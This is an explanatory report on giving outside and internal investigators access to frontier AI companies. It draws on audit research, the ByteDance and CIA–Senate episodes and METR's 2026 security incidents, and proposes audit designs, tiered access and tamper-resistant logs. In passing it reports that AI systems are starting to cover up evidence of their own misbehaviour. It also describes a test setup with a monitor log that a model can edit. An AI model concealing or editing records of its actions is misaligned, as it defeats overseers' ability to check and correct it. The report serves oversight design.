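The New York Fed said it dismissed Segarra because of her performance and denied that her findings played any part. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right. The law she sued under protected reports of violations of laws or regulations, and the judge held that the Fed's guidance on conflicts of interest was neither. Segarra also chose what to record, and one examiner's experience cannot show how common such pressure was. But Beim had described much the same culture two years before she arrived, based on interviews with other people.

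Both accounts suggest that capture depends partly on the investigator's own employer. Segarra's dispute was with her superiors at the Fed, who had their own relationship with Goldman to protect. Similarly, an assessor inside an AI company might write a blunt finding that managers at METR or Apollo would like to soften to keep the arrangement going. It would help if a second person at the assessor's organisation, who never works inside the company, decided whether the evidence supports the finding. Rotating the embedded staff regularly would also help, although each new arrival would have to learn the company's systems.

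### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

The writer SE Gyges thinks METR can't do the job at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic announced its terms, argues that METR is not independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. To Gyges, presenting such an arrangement as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

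Gyges questions METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. He suspects METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it applied that standard.

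METR can reply that it has dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, which is money. It takes no payment for its assessments, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. METR says on its page about the organisation that it publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses in each report any conflict it could not remove. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, for its own research as well as for evaluations, so it would lose something if a company cut it off.

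This addresses the concern about money well but the concern about friendship only partly, because disclosing a social tie doesn't remove its influence. The field is small, and a rule against all such ties might exclude most of the people who can do the work. METR could instead keep anyone with a close personal tie to Anthropic off that assessment, as an audit firm would, and have people without such ties review the draft.

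METR's size is a more practical problem. It lists about 25 technical staff, so sending six people to one company takes the equivalent of about a quarter of them. It could not do the same at all six companies in the White House's agreement on AI without hiring many more people. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has money to grow. But trained evaluators are probably scarcer than donations, and AI companies compete to hire them.

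Six people also can't watch everything a large AI company does, but they don't need to if they can choose where to look. A reviewed team that doesn't know which logs an assessor will read has a reason to keep all of them in order. The value of six assessors therefore depends heavily on whether the company lets them choose, which is another reason the dispute over Apollo's scope matters.

The objection about authority is the strongest of the three. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. METR could still do some investigating after that, because it can test released models without permission. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families that METR carried out without any company's involvement. But METR would be back to testing finished models, with all the gaps that Apollo describes.

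People would at least notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement, because it announced the arrangement publicly and would have to explain why six assessors had left. Anthropic could draw less attention by narrowing their access, answering more slowly or redacting more. METR's right to describe redactions helps only with the last of these. A contract with a minimum term and a notice period, during which METR kept full access and the right to publish, would protect METR better than Anthropic's fear of bad publicity.

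Gyges is right that METR cannot check Anthropic the way a regulator checks a bank, but that does not make METR's presence worthless or a trick. METR has found fault with Anthropic's evidence more than once, and legislators learned something they wanted to know from its November assessment. A voluntary assessor can supply information, but someone must have the power to act on it.

### From invitations to requirements

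Companies use "embedded", "audit" and "assessment" for very different amounts of scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to show how much confidence an audit can support.

At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the next level, they have deeper access to non-public information, examine the company as a whole, and rely less on its own statements. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the next as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The upper levels would need further research.

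On this scale, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look closest to the baseline. METR's work at Anthropic seems nearer the next level, because METR's team can move between systems and talk to staff. Neither arrangement would reliably catch a company that set out to hide something. Such a label would have helped in November, when the public had to work out from four separate announcements how far OpenAI's programme fell short of "employee-like access".

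Governments have begun pushing companies towards outside audits. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

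The order of those dates is awkward because companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards for the controls those auditors may have to examine. The deadline also makes it easy to satisfy the commitment with a narrow contract, such as a six-week review of a few evaluations. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its four pilots as fulfilling its promises under the Accord and did not mention its chief executive's stronger pledge.

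Six companies are unlikely to find enough assessors who will work for free, so some companies will probably pay theirs, as they pay the firms that audit their accounts. Companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigns the assessors, which would let the work grow without each company choosing and paying its own.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. These evaluators would resemble bank examiners much more than METR's team does, because a company could not end their visit and someone with legal authority could act on their findings.

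The draft was not law on 4 December, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The government would also need to recruit people who understand how companies train the most advanced models. OpenAI argues that the government currently lacks the expertise to evaluate these models. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce would be obvious recruits, and they would bring the practical knowledge that the voluntary programmes are now producing. But hiring them would leave the outside bodies with fewer experienced people just as more companies need assessors.

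## Does dependence change what investigators report?

METR needs Anthropic's permission to work there, but it has still criticised the company's evidence in public. People who argue for independent investigators usually assume that dependence changes investigators' findings, and this example counts against that. However, readers can't tell from METR's reports whether its criticism would have been harsher if Anthropic could not ask it to leave.

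It is disputed whether investigators who depend on the investigated team would report the same facts differently from those who don't. One such difference would be playing down a fault after seeing it in the logs. An investigator who never receives the logs may miss the fault but still report honestly.

Investigators may depend on the party they review for pay, career prospects or access. A company may hire and pay its own auditor, and an auditor may hope to become a manager at the company under review. An assessor may need the company's staff to issue logins and answer questions. Evidence about one kind of dependence may not apply to the others.

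### Pollution audits in Gujarat

To measure the effect of dependence, researchers need to know what the investigators should have reported. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that established this by measuring pollution a second time. The researchers ran it with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

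Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

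The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
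- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

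| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, colleges | Reformed system, auditors | Reformed system, colleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants (approximate) | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it), airborne particles | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the colleges'. The reforms cut this gap by about 80%. Auditors under the old system also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not remarkably clean. This became less common after the reforms but did not stop.

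To check whether the reformed system had simply attracted more honest auditors, the researchers looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it worked under the reformed system. A stricter comparison, which allows for real differences in pollution between the plants, also favoured the reforms but was too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

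Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. The regulator rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when pollution was more than ten times the limit, so accurate reports mattered most to plants that risked severe penalties.

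### Why no single reform gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, and their sample was too small to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to work together. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep filing false reports. With checks but no random assignment, an auditor could still win business by being lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

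Two results suggest that checking auditors' work and rewarding accuracy matter, as well as removing the client's power to choose and pay the auditor. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also seemed to become more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they expected checks there too.

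The experiment did not change auditors' access to plants. Under both systems, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. Duflo and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the terms auditors work under can change what they report, but the results do not show what would happen if auditors could enter a plant whenever they liked.

### Pressure on internal auditors

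Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, based the findings in *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015) on a survey of about 500 chief audit executives in North America. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' summary, *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), nearly 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding. 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and nearly 32% said they had been sent to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

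These figures show that pressure is common, but they don't measure how often it works, because they include both chief audit executives who refused an instruction and those who obeyed it. The Journal of Accountancy's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) describes an IT director at a large US retailer who wanted key findings about serious technical faults removed from a report. The chief audit executive was confident in the evidence and reported the findings. In other cases, the two sides resolved a request to change a finding by discussing it. An executive who asks for a change may also be right that the finding is wrong.

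In her slides, Miller describes a "flash survey" supplemented by 23 interviews and a focus group, but she gives no response rate. People who had experienced pressure may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covers whole careers, so a single instruction many years ago would count.

A larger survey in 2015, described in Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure*, produced lower figures. It covered 14,518 internal auditors of all ranks in 166 countries. Of those who answered the question, 23% said somebody had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and 11% said they preferred not to answer. Rittenberg adds the two to get 34%, but people can decline a question for many reasons. Among chief audit executives the figure was 29%, about half the North American result. The different countries and wording may explain much of the gap. The institute distributed this survey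 through email lists, websites and social media, so it does not represent all auditors either.

Some of the pressure came from people other than those under review. Of the staff auditors who had felt pressure, 44% named their own audit department as a source, though some of their managers may have been correcting weak findings by inexperienced staff. Of the chief audit executives who had felt pressure, 12% named the board of directors and 6% named the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees auditing. A board that guarantees access can therefore also apply pressure.

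In the survey, as reported by CFO, a magazine for finance executives, 33% of auditors who had resisted pressure said they had been excluded from meetings as a result, and 18% said they had lost opportunities. Only 4% reported budget cuts, and 1% a pay cut. Miller also lists restricted access to information among the consequences that auditors described in her research. Companies seem more likely to punish these auditors by excluding them than by cutting their pay, perhaps because exclusion is easier to deny.

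Neither survey compares dependent investigators with independent ones who had the same evidence, and neither does Boeing's survey of its own safety reviewers. In July 2025, South Africa's institute for internal auditors said it had received reports of auditors facing intimidation and pressure to conceal critical findings (ITWeb, *Protect internal auditors now*, 2025). Such reports don't make this comparison either, and they cannot show how common the problem is.

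### Auditors who hope to become managers

Many companies use internal audit to train future managers. *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier finding that most Fortune 500 companies regularly moved internal auditors into operational management. An auditor in such a company may soon work for someone whose department they are auditing.

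Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised …?*, tested this kind of dependence in an experiment with 74 internal auditors. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with managers who wanted to use aggressive accounting to report revenue.

Rose and colleagues also found that a more powerful audit committee made the auditors less objective. One possible explanation is that the auditors assumed a strong committee would catch the problem itself. The result suggests that a stronger board does not always make auditors more independent.

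Another experiment, reported in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect …* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018), produced mixed results. The researchers gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. They varied whether internal audit was a training post and whether the auditors reported to management or the committee.

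Auditors who reported to management assessed the risks closer to the way management wanted when internal audit was a training post. When it was not, the reporting line made no significant difference to their assessments. This suggests that reporting to the board matters most when auditors have something to gain from management. Auditors also recommended the investment more favourably, as management preferred, when internal audit was a training post. Unexpectedly, they gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management.

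Both experiments used hypothetical cases, in which nobody's promotion was really at stake. Christ and colleagues studied real companies. They interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two audit committee chairs, then used company data to test ideas from the interviews. Companies that rotated their auditors into management had poorer financial reporting. They also found that stable leadership of the audit team and good oversight by the audit committee could reduce the problem. Companies that rotate their auditors may differ from others in many ways, so this study cannot prove that career hopes caused the difference. But the result is consistent with the experiments, and it suggests that a company can keep the training programme and limit the damage.

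Independence may also do little to help auditors who lack skill. The accounting study *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* provides evidence that internal audit improves the monitoring of financial reports only when the auditors are both competent and independent. If an AI company gave full independence to auditors who didn't understand model training, their findings might not improve.

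### How far this applies to AI

The evidence from Gujarat is most relevant to outside auditors whom AI companies choose and pay. The six companies that promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of 2026 could easily create this arrangement. Brundage and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They recommend payment models that avoid direct financial dependence, and want the field to address the problem before it grows much larger.

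The effect seen among Gujarat's pollution auditors could be smaller among AI assessors, because there are few of them and METR or Apollo Research could lose the trust that makes their work useful if they became known for leniency. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in a market with few firms have better reasons to protect their reputations, but note that US experience suggests this is not enough without regulation. The effect could instead be larger, because a pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, while an AI assessor often has to decide whether a fault is "serious" or "moderate" and can soften that judgement without writing anything false.

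The repeat measurements would work well for AI assessments. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests. Any disagreement would be easier to interpret than in a factory audit, because a saved checkpoint does not change from day to day as a factory's pollution does. The second team could also rate each fault from the same evidence without seeing the first team's ratings, but it could not recover information from interviews that never took place.

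Both employees and outside assessors can depend on the company they investigate for their careers. An AI company that staffed its audit team with engineers on their way to management would recreate the conditions in Rose and colleagues' experiment. Assessors who hope to work for a company they review have a similar reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

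None of these studies varied access. It is reasonable to expect that fear of losing access would work like an auditor's fear of losing a paying client, although an AI company that shuts out METR takes away no fee and may attract bad publicity. METR would still lose the chance to do work it considers important, and some assessors may care about that more than money.

### An experiment on access

Researchers could test the effect of access by asking people to review systems with known faults. A model with public weights would be enough. They could build a set of training records and safeguards around it and plant faults in them, such as a data filter that hides the model's hacking ability or a monitor whose log the model can edit. Some copies should also contain features that look suspicious but are harmless, because an independent reviewer might report too much.

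Each reviewer would examine four systems over several weeks, working with a team of engineers who earn a bonus if the report is favourable. All the reviewers would receive the same fixed fee and have no prospect of a job with the engineers, which would keep pay and career out of the comparison. The researchers would randomly divide the reviewers into three groups:

- Reviewers with standing access would have every login and record from the start.
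- Reviewers in the team group would have to ask the engineers, who would read each report before deciding how to answer requests in the next review.
- Reviewers in the administrator group would ask someone who never sees the reports. Each would be paired with a reviewer in the team group and face the same delays and refusals.

The administrator group is needed because requesting access can slow reviewers down, so they find less, and may also make them afraid to report what they find. Reviewers would record every suspected fault in notes that only the researchers could read, and an independent panel would rate the severity of each planted fault in advance. The table gives invented results for systems with 20 planted faults.

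| Group (all figures invented) | Faults found | Faults reported at full severity | Share of found faults reported in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Requests to an administrator | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Requests to the reviewed team | 10 | 6 | 60% |

In this example, reviewers who depend on the team report six fewer faults in full than those with standing access. Four of the six are due to slow or refused access, because the administrator group also reports four fewer. The other two are due to softening. If the real results looked like this, faster access would help more than measures to make reviewers braver. If the administrator group and the team-dependent group reported the same share of the faults they found, the experiment would have found no sign of softening.

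The final review would be a further test. If reviewers know it is the last, they have no future access to protect, so those in the team group should report more fully than before. The same prediction follows from the earlier numerical illustration, in which the investigator has less reason to soften a finding when fewer reviews remain.

The experiment would be affordable but would need about 84 reviewers, 28 in each of three groups. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that the share of faults reviewers report in full varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Organisations such as METR are too small to supply that many reviewers, so most would have to be security testers, auditors or graduate students. The method has a precedent in an experiment on rotating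 financial auditors. According to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), that experiment let researchers see how often managers lied and how often auditors believed them, which ordinary company records do not show.

Reviewers might be more willing to criticize a team in an experiment than at work, because they would have only a few weeks of access to lose and would know that researchers were reading their notes. Finding no effect would therefore be less convincing than finding that reviewers softened their reports. A large AI company could then run a trial on its own internal reviews, randomly giving half the reviewers standing access for a year and having someone else recheck a fifth of their work. The company would not know every fault in its real systems, but its reviewers would risk straining relationships with real colleagues.

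## What wide access costs, and how it can be limited

Standing access would remove one reason for investigators to soften their reports. It would also let more people leak a company's secrets, lose them to hackers or pry into users' private lives. These dangers are real even when the people citing them have something to hide. Organisations have often cited them when restricting or punishing investigators. The FBI's lawyers pointed to privacy laws, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers over shared information.

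### The case for restricting investigators

The harm from a leak can be permanent. If a thief copies a model's weights from an investigator's laptop, nobody can get every copy back, and the thief can train away the model's safeguards. A delay is easier to make up for, because if the investigator waits three weeks for the weights, the company can postpone the launch by the same amount. A company that is unsure about a request therefore has some reason to refuse at first and reconsider later.

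Documents about safeguards carry a different risk. Gomez and colleagues warn that someone who knows how a company's controls work can design an attack to get around them. The investigator's own draft report may be even more useful to an attacker, because it collects the weaknesses in one place.

Outside assessors also hold secrets from several companies at once. A thief who broke into METR might obtain material from both Anthropic and OpenAI without defeating either company's security.

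Investigators are hard to supervise because their job is to look into other people's work. If a payroll clerk opens a stranger's chat history, the company can assume something is wrong, but an investigator might have a good reason to open it. In both cases, the stranger never agreed to have their chats read.

The risk an investigator adds depends on how many people already have access. Suppose 300 engineers can read a company's training logs but only 20 people can copy the weights. Giving six investigators both kinds of access would increase the first group by 2% and the second by 30%. The company would then have a weak reason to refuse access to the logs and a much stronger one to keep the weights on its own machines.

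### How ByteDance's auditors tracked journalists

In the summer of 2022 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, began looking for employees who had leaked internal material to the press. Wagner (2022) reported in *TikTok’s latest data privacy blunder will ‘significantly’ undermine public trust* that members of ByteDance's internal audit team ran the search. They obtained data from journalists' TikTok accounts, including IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and give its rough location.

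The auditors tried to find out whether the journalists had been in the same places as employees suspected of leaking. They failed, partly because the locations were too approximate, according to TRT World's *China's ByteDance finds employees obtained TikTok data of two journalists* (2022). Asian Lite's *TikTok employees inappropriately obtained data of US journalists* (2022) names the two journalists as Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* and Emily Baker-White, who had moved from BuzzFeed to *Forbes*.

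*Forbes* then reported that ByteDance staff planned to use TikTok to track the location of some Americans. ByteDance ordered a second investigation, by its compliance team and an outside law firm, which uncovered what the auditors had done. The company's general counsel told staff about the findings by email on 22 December. The same day, *Forbes* said that ByteDance had tracked several *Forbes* journalists in a "covert surveillance campaign", which goes further than the company's admission.

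Accounts of the punishments differ slightly. Wagner, citing the *New York Times*, reported one resignation and three dismissals. Reuters, in Inquirer Technology's *ByteDance finds employees obtained TikTok user data of two journalists* (2022), reported four dismissals, two in China and two in the United States. ByteDance also restructured the audit department, moved investigations out of it and removed its access to US data.

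The TikTok case is a serious objection to giving internal auditors the unrestricted access that their professional standards recommend. The company's chief executive said the staff had "misused their authority", so they apparently already had the access they needed. The inquiry that caught them began only after a news story. However, they were looking for leakers on the company's behalf, which is very different from a safety review. A company could forbid auditors to use their access to identify journalists' sources or whistleblowers, and have someone outside the department check their searches.

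ByteDance's remedy had a cost too. Auditors who cannot see any US data cannot check for themselves how well the company protects it.

### What attackers took from METR

On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents it had in the first half of the year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the server's AI-written software silently turned off its login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, a password that lets programs use a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model use, which the developer had been giving METR for free.

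METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The key also had no spending limit.

In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to reach the most advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

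Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts exposed a database containing unpublished results. Visitors could read the data but not change it. METR had meant the database to cover only non-sensitive models but had included some sensitive material by mistake. It took the viewer offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

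| METR's category of data | Examples | What happened, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Public transcripts and results | Already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results on public models; keys to those models | An attacker stole and used one key in March; the May bug exposed unpublished results |
| Sensitive model access | Output from unreleased models; models' hidden reasoning; keys to models without safeguards | The May bug exposed some output, but METR believes the attackers did not obtain it |
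| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates, companies' internal incidents | METR believes nobody reached it |

METR's security consultant, Calif, confirmed METR's findings on the March theft. METR's confidence that the attackers did not get the sensitive transcripts in May is based on evidence that they tried the faulty tool only briefly. To get the transcripts, they would have had to discover the bug, then find and download the right files without triggering an error.

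METR has an interest in reassuring the companies that trust it with secrets. It showed several of them the account before publication and made minor wording changes in response. But it also admitted restoring a faulty tool during an attack, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

Keeping the categories separate limited the damage in March, because the stolen key worked only on public models. The separation was less reliable in May, when it depended on staff having put each file in the right place. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public tools onto separate systems, made its credentials expire sooner and begun recording more database queries.

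### The Senate's computers at the CIA

An organisation under investigation can also use security rules to control the investigation. In March 2009 the US Senate's intelligence committee voted 14 to 1 to examine how the CIA had detained and interrogated prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee wanted the documents sent to its own offices, but the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, offered to make them available in a secure building in Virginia instead.

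Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said in her Senate speech *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014) that the CIA had agreed to supply computers with a drive separate from its own networks. The only CIA employees allowed into the committee's part of the system were computer staff, who could not share what they saw there without the committee's permission. CIA contractors read 6.2 million pages, each more than once, before the committee's staff received them.

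The CIA had good reason to be careful, since the files named its officers and sources and gave the locations of secret prisons. But it also owned and ran the computers the Senate staff used, and monitored everything they did on them.

In May 2010 the Senate staff noticed some documents had disappeared. According to Feinstein, CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed computer contractors, then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. She said the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 in May. The CIA apologised, and both the agency and the White House promised that it would not happen again.

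The CIA later set up a review board to consider whether to discipline anyone over a 2014 search of the committee's drive. In its *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015), the board found that 926 documents had been removed, all in May 2010. The CIA had released them by mistake before checking whether the president could keep them confidential. After the White House reviewed them, the CIA returned most and withheld the rest.

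That search concerned the "Panetta review", an internal CIA analysis of the same records. Senate staff had found drafts of it in 2010 with a search tool that the CIA provided. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged significant wrongdoing and conceded points that the CIA's official response to the committee disputed. The CIA regarded the drafts as privileged. Dilanian (2014) reported in *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* that several officials said a fault in the CIA's firewall had let the Senate staff see them.

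By January 2014 CIA lawyers suspected that the committee had a copy. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes what followed. A lawyer told three computer specialists to use their administrator rights to look through the committee's drive, which they did three times between 9 and 12 January. Two lawyers also had a monitoring team examine its existing records of the Senate staff's activity. On 14 January John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, ordered everyone to stop. The security office still carried out its own review, searching the emails of the committee's majority staff.

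The CIA then reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. The acting general counsel who filed the report had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the detention programme. Feinstein said the committee's study mentioned him more than 1,600 times and called his report a "potential effort to intimidate" her staff.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) criticised the CIA on nearly every point. The review board disagreed with much of it.

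| Question | Inspector general | Review board |
|---|---|---|
| Was the search of the committee's drive proper? | No: five employees improperly entered it or caused others to | The five had acted reasonably and deserved no discipline |
| What had the two sides agreed? | Letters from 2009 created a common understanding that only computer administrators would enter, for administration | Nothing clear about what to do if the CIA suspected a security breach |
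| How far did the email review go? | The security office searched all the majority staff's emails for keywords and read some | Reading staff emails was inappropriate, but it involved only five, none of consequence |
| Were the computer specialists open with the inspector general? | No, they showed a lack of candour | The evidence did not support this, and the inspector general's interview records were incomplete |
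| Was the report of a possible crime justified? | No, its author had received inaccurate information | It was not the five employees who had supplied the basis for the report |

The Justice Department did not open a criminal investigation of either side. Brennan, who had said in March 2014 that the CIA "wouldn't do that", apologised to the committee's leaders in July.

The board was right that nobody had written a procedure for suspected breaches. But its report quotes a 2009 letter in which Panetta said the two staffs could resolve "any remaining security or logistical concerns". This wording suggests that the CIA should have asked the committee before searching its drive. Feinstein cited the same words in her published list of 15 errors and omissions in the board's report.

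The board's membership also weakens its conclusions. A CIA (2015) statement lists the members as former senator Evan Bayh, former White House counsel Bob Bauer and three senior career CIA officers. Bauer had dealt with Feinstein's complaint about the removed documents in 2010, and the board later used that episode as evidence of what the CIA was allowed to do, so he was close to reviewing his own work.

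The 2014 search came too late to influence the study, which the committee had approved in December 2012. The removals in 2010 could have done more harm, because the staff were still gathering evidence and never got all the documents back. The board's most useful recommendation was that, before anyone uses a shared network, both sides should sign an agreement covering who owns it, who monitors it and how to report an incident. METR's staff at Anthropic use laptops that the company supplies, so they need the same kind of agreement.

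### Five technical limits

Under tiered access, a company sorts its material by how much harm a leak could do, then gives each investigator only the levels they need. Gomez and colleagues suggest two tiers for auditors, in which generalists would read policies and governance documents through the ordinary company systems, and technical specialists could also examine weights and security test logs under much stricter conditions. A team under review could put embarrassing files on the most restricted level, so somebody else should sort the files. Investigators should also see a list of the files at every level so they can request any they are missing.

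The stricter conditions usually mean a clean room, a closed workspace that is either a physical room or a remote desktop. The investigator can read files and run approved tools but cannot reach the internet, copy text out, plug in a drive or take a screenshot. Someone checks the investigator's notes for secrets before the investigator can take them out. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest a secure room at the company's headquarters.

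Working on site can be productive even when time is short. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

Time-limited credentials stop working after a set period. If METR's stolen key had expired after one week, and the attacker had spent at a steady rate, the loss would have been about $200,000 instead of $600,000. But the attacker had also set up lasting access to the server and might have taken the replacement key. Investigators can keep standing access with short-lived keys if the keys renew automatically, because their permission continues when the key changes. If the reviewed team has to approve each renewal, it can end a review by not approving the next one.

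With read-only logs, investigators can read records but not change them. The reviewed team should not be able to change them either. One way to prevent this is to copy each entry, as the system writes it, to a separate store that other people run. The store keeps a hash of each entry, a short code that stops matching if anyone edits the entry. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. However, read-only access does not keep data secret, as METR's exposed database showed.

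The last limit is a record of what each investigator searched for and when. Such a record could have exposed the ByteDance auditors' searches if somebody outside their department had read it. But it can also reveal an investigator's suspicions to people who shouldn't know them. The CIA used its monitoring records to find out which documents Senate staff had opened. A company can reduce this danger by giving the record to a custodian with no stake in the review. Software could alert the custodian to a few obvious abuses, such as a mass download or a search for a journalist's name. Opening the full record would require a written reason and a second person's approval. If the investigator is an outside assessor, that second person could work for the assessor's organisation.

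| Limit | Who should run it | What it protects | What the investigator may fail to learn | Whether the reviewed team can watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | A security or audit officer outside the team | Material the task does not require | What is in files above their level | It may hear of requests for a higher level |
| Clean room | Security staff who do not report to the launch executive | Weights and other material that is dangerous to copy | Anything that requires outside tools or data | Yes, if it runs the machines or checks the notes |
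| Time-limited credentials | The staff who manage company logins | Systems, after a theft or an investigator's departure | Faults that appear after the key expires | It may know the end date and wait |
| Read-only logs | Staff who run a separate log store | The evidence, against tampering | Events that nobody recorded, or entries already deleted | Only if it can see activity in the store |
| Query records | A custodian with no stake in the review | Users and staff, against prying | Whatever they avoid searching for because someone may be watching | Yes, unless the custodian keeps the record from it |

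### An example: the training logs

Suppose the investigator in the imaginary model review suspects that the low hacking score came from a filter that removed too much code from the training data. The training logs could show this, but they also contain personal data and details of how the training data was put together, which competitors would want.

On Monday the investigator asks internal audit, which runs the log store, to preserve six months of training logs. Panetta gave CIA staff a similar order in May 2009, before the Senate's document review began. The request reveals little about the filter because it covers everything from those months.

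The investigator starts with the lowest level of access, which shows settings and totals but no text. They show that the filter removed 2% of code files in March and 31% in April, after somebody changed a setting. Many reviews could stop at this level, without anyone reading private data.

The totals do not show whether the removed files were dangerous or ordinary. The investigator enters a clean room with a ten-day key that renews automatically, and reads a random sample of 400 of the 50,000 files removed in April. Of these, 120 (30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points) are ordinary lessons about computer networks that the filter should have kept, so it probably removed between 13,000 and 17,000 such files by mistake. The investigator takes only the counts out of the room. A security officer with no part in the launch checks the counts for secrets but cannot change the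 conclusion.

The filter may explain the low score, but the model could still be dangerous, because someone who stole the weights could train it on the material the filter removed. The investigator asks the security staff to train a copy on that material inside the clean room and report the new score. This keeps the weights where they are, but the investigator depends on the security staff to run the test properly, so it would help to watch them do it.

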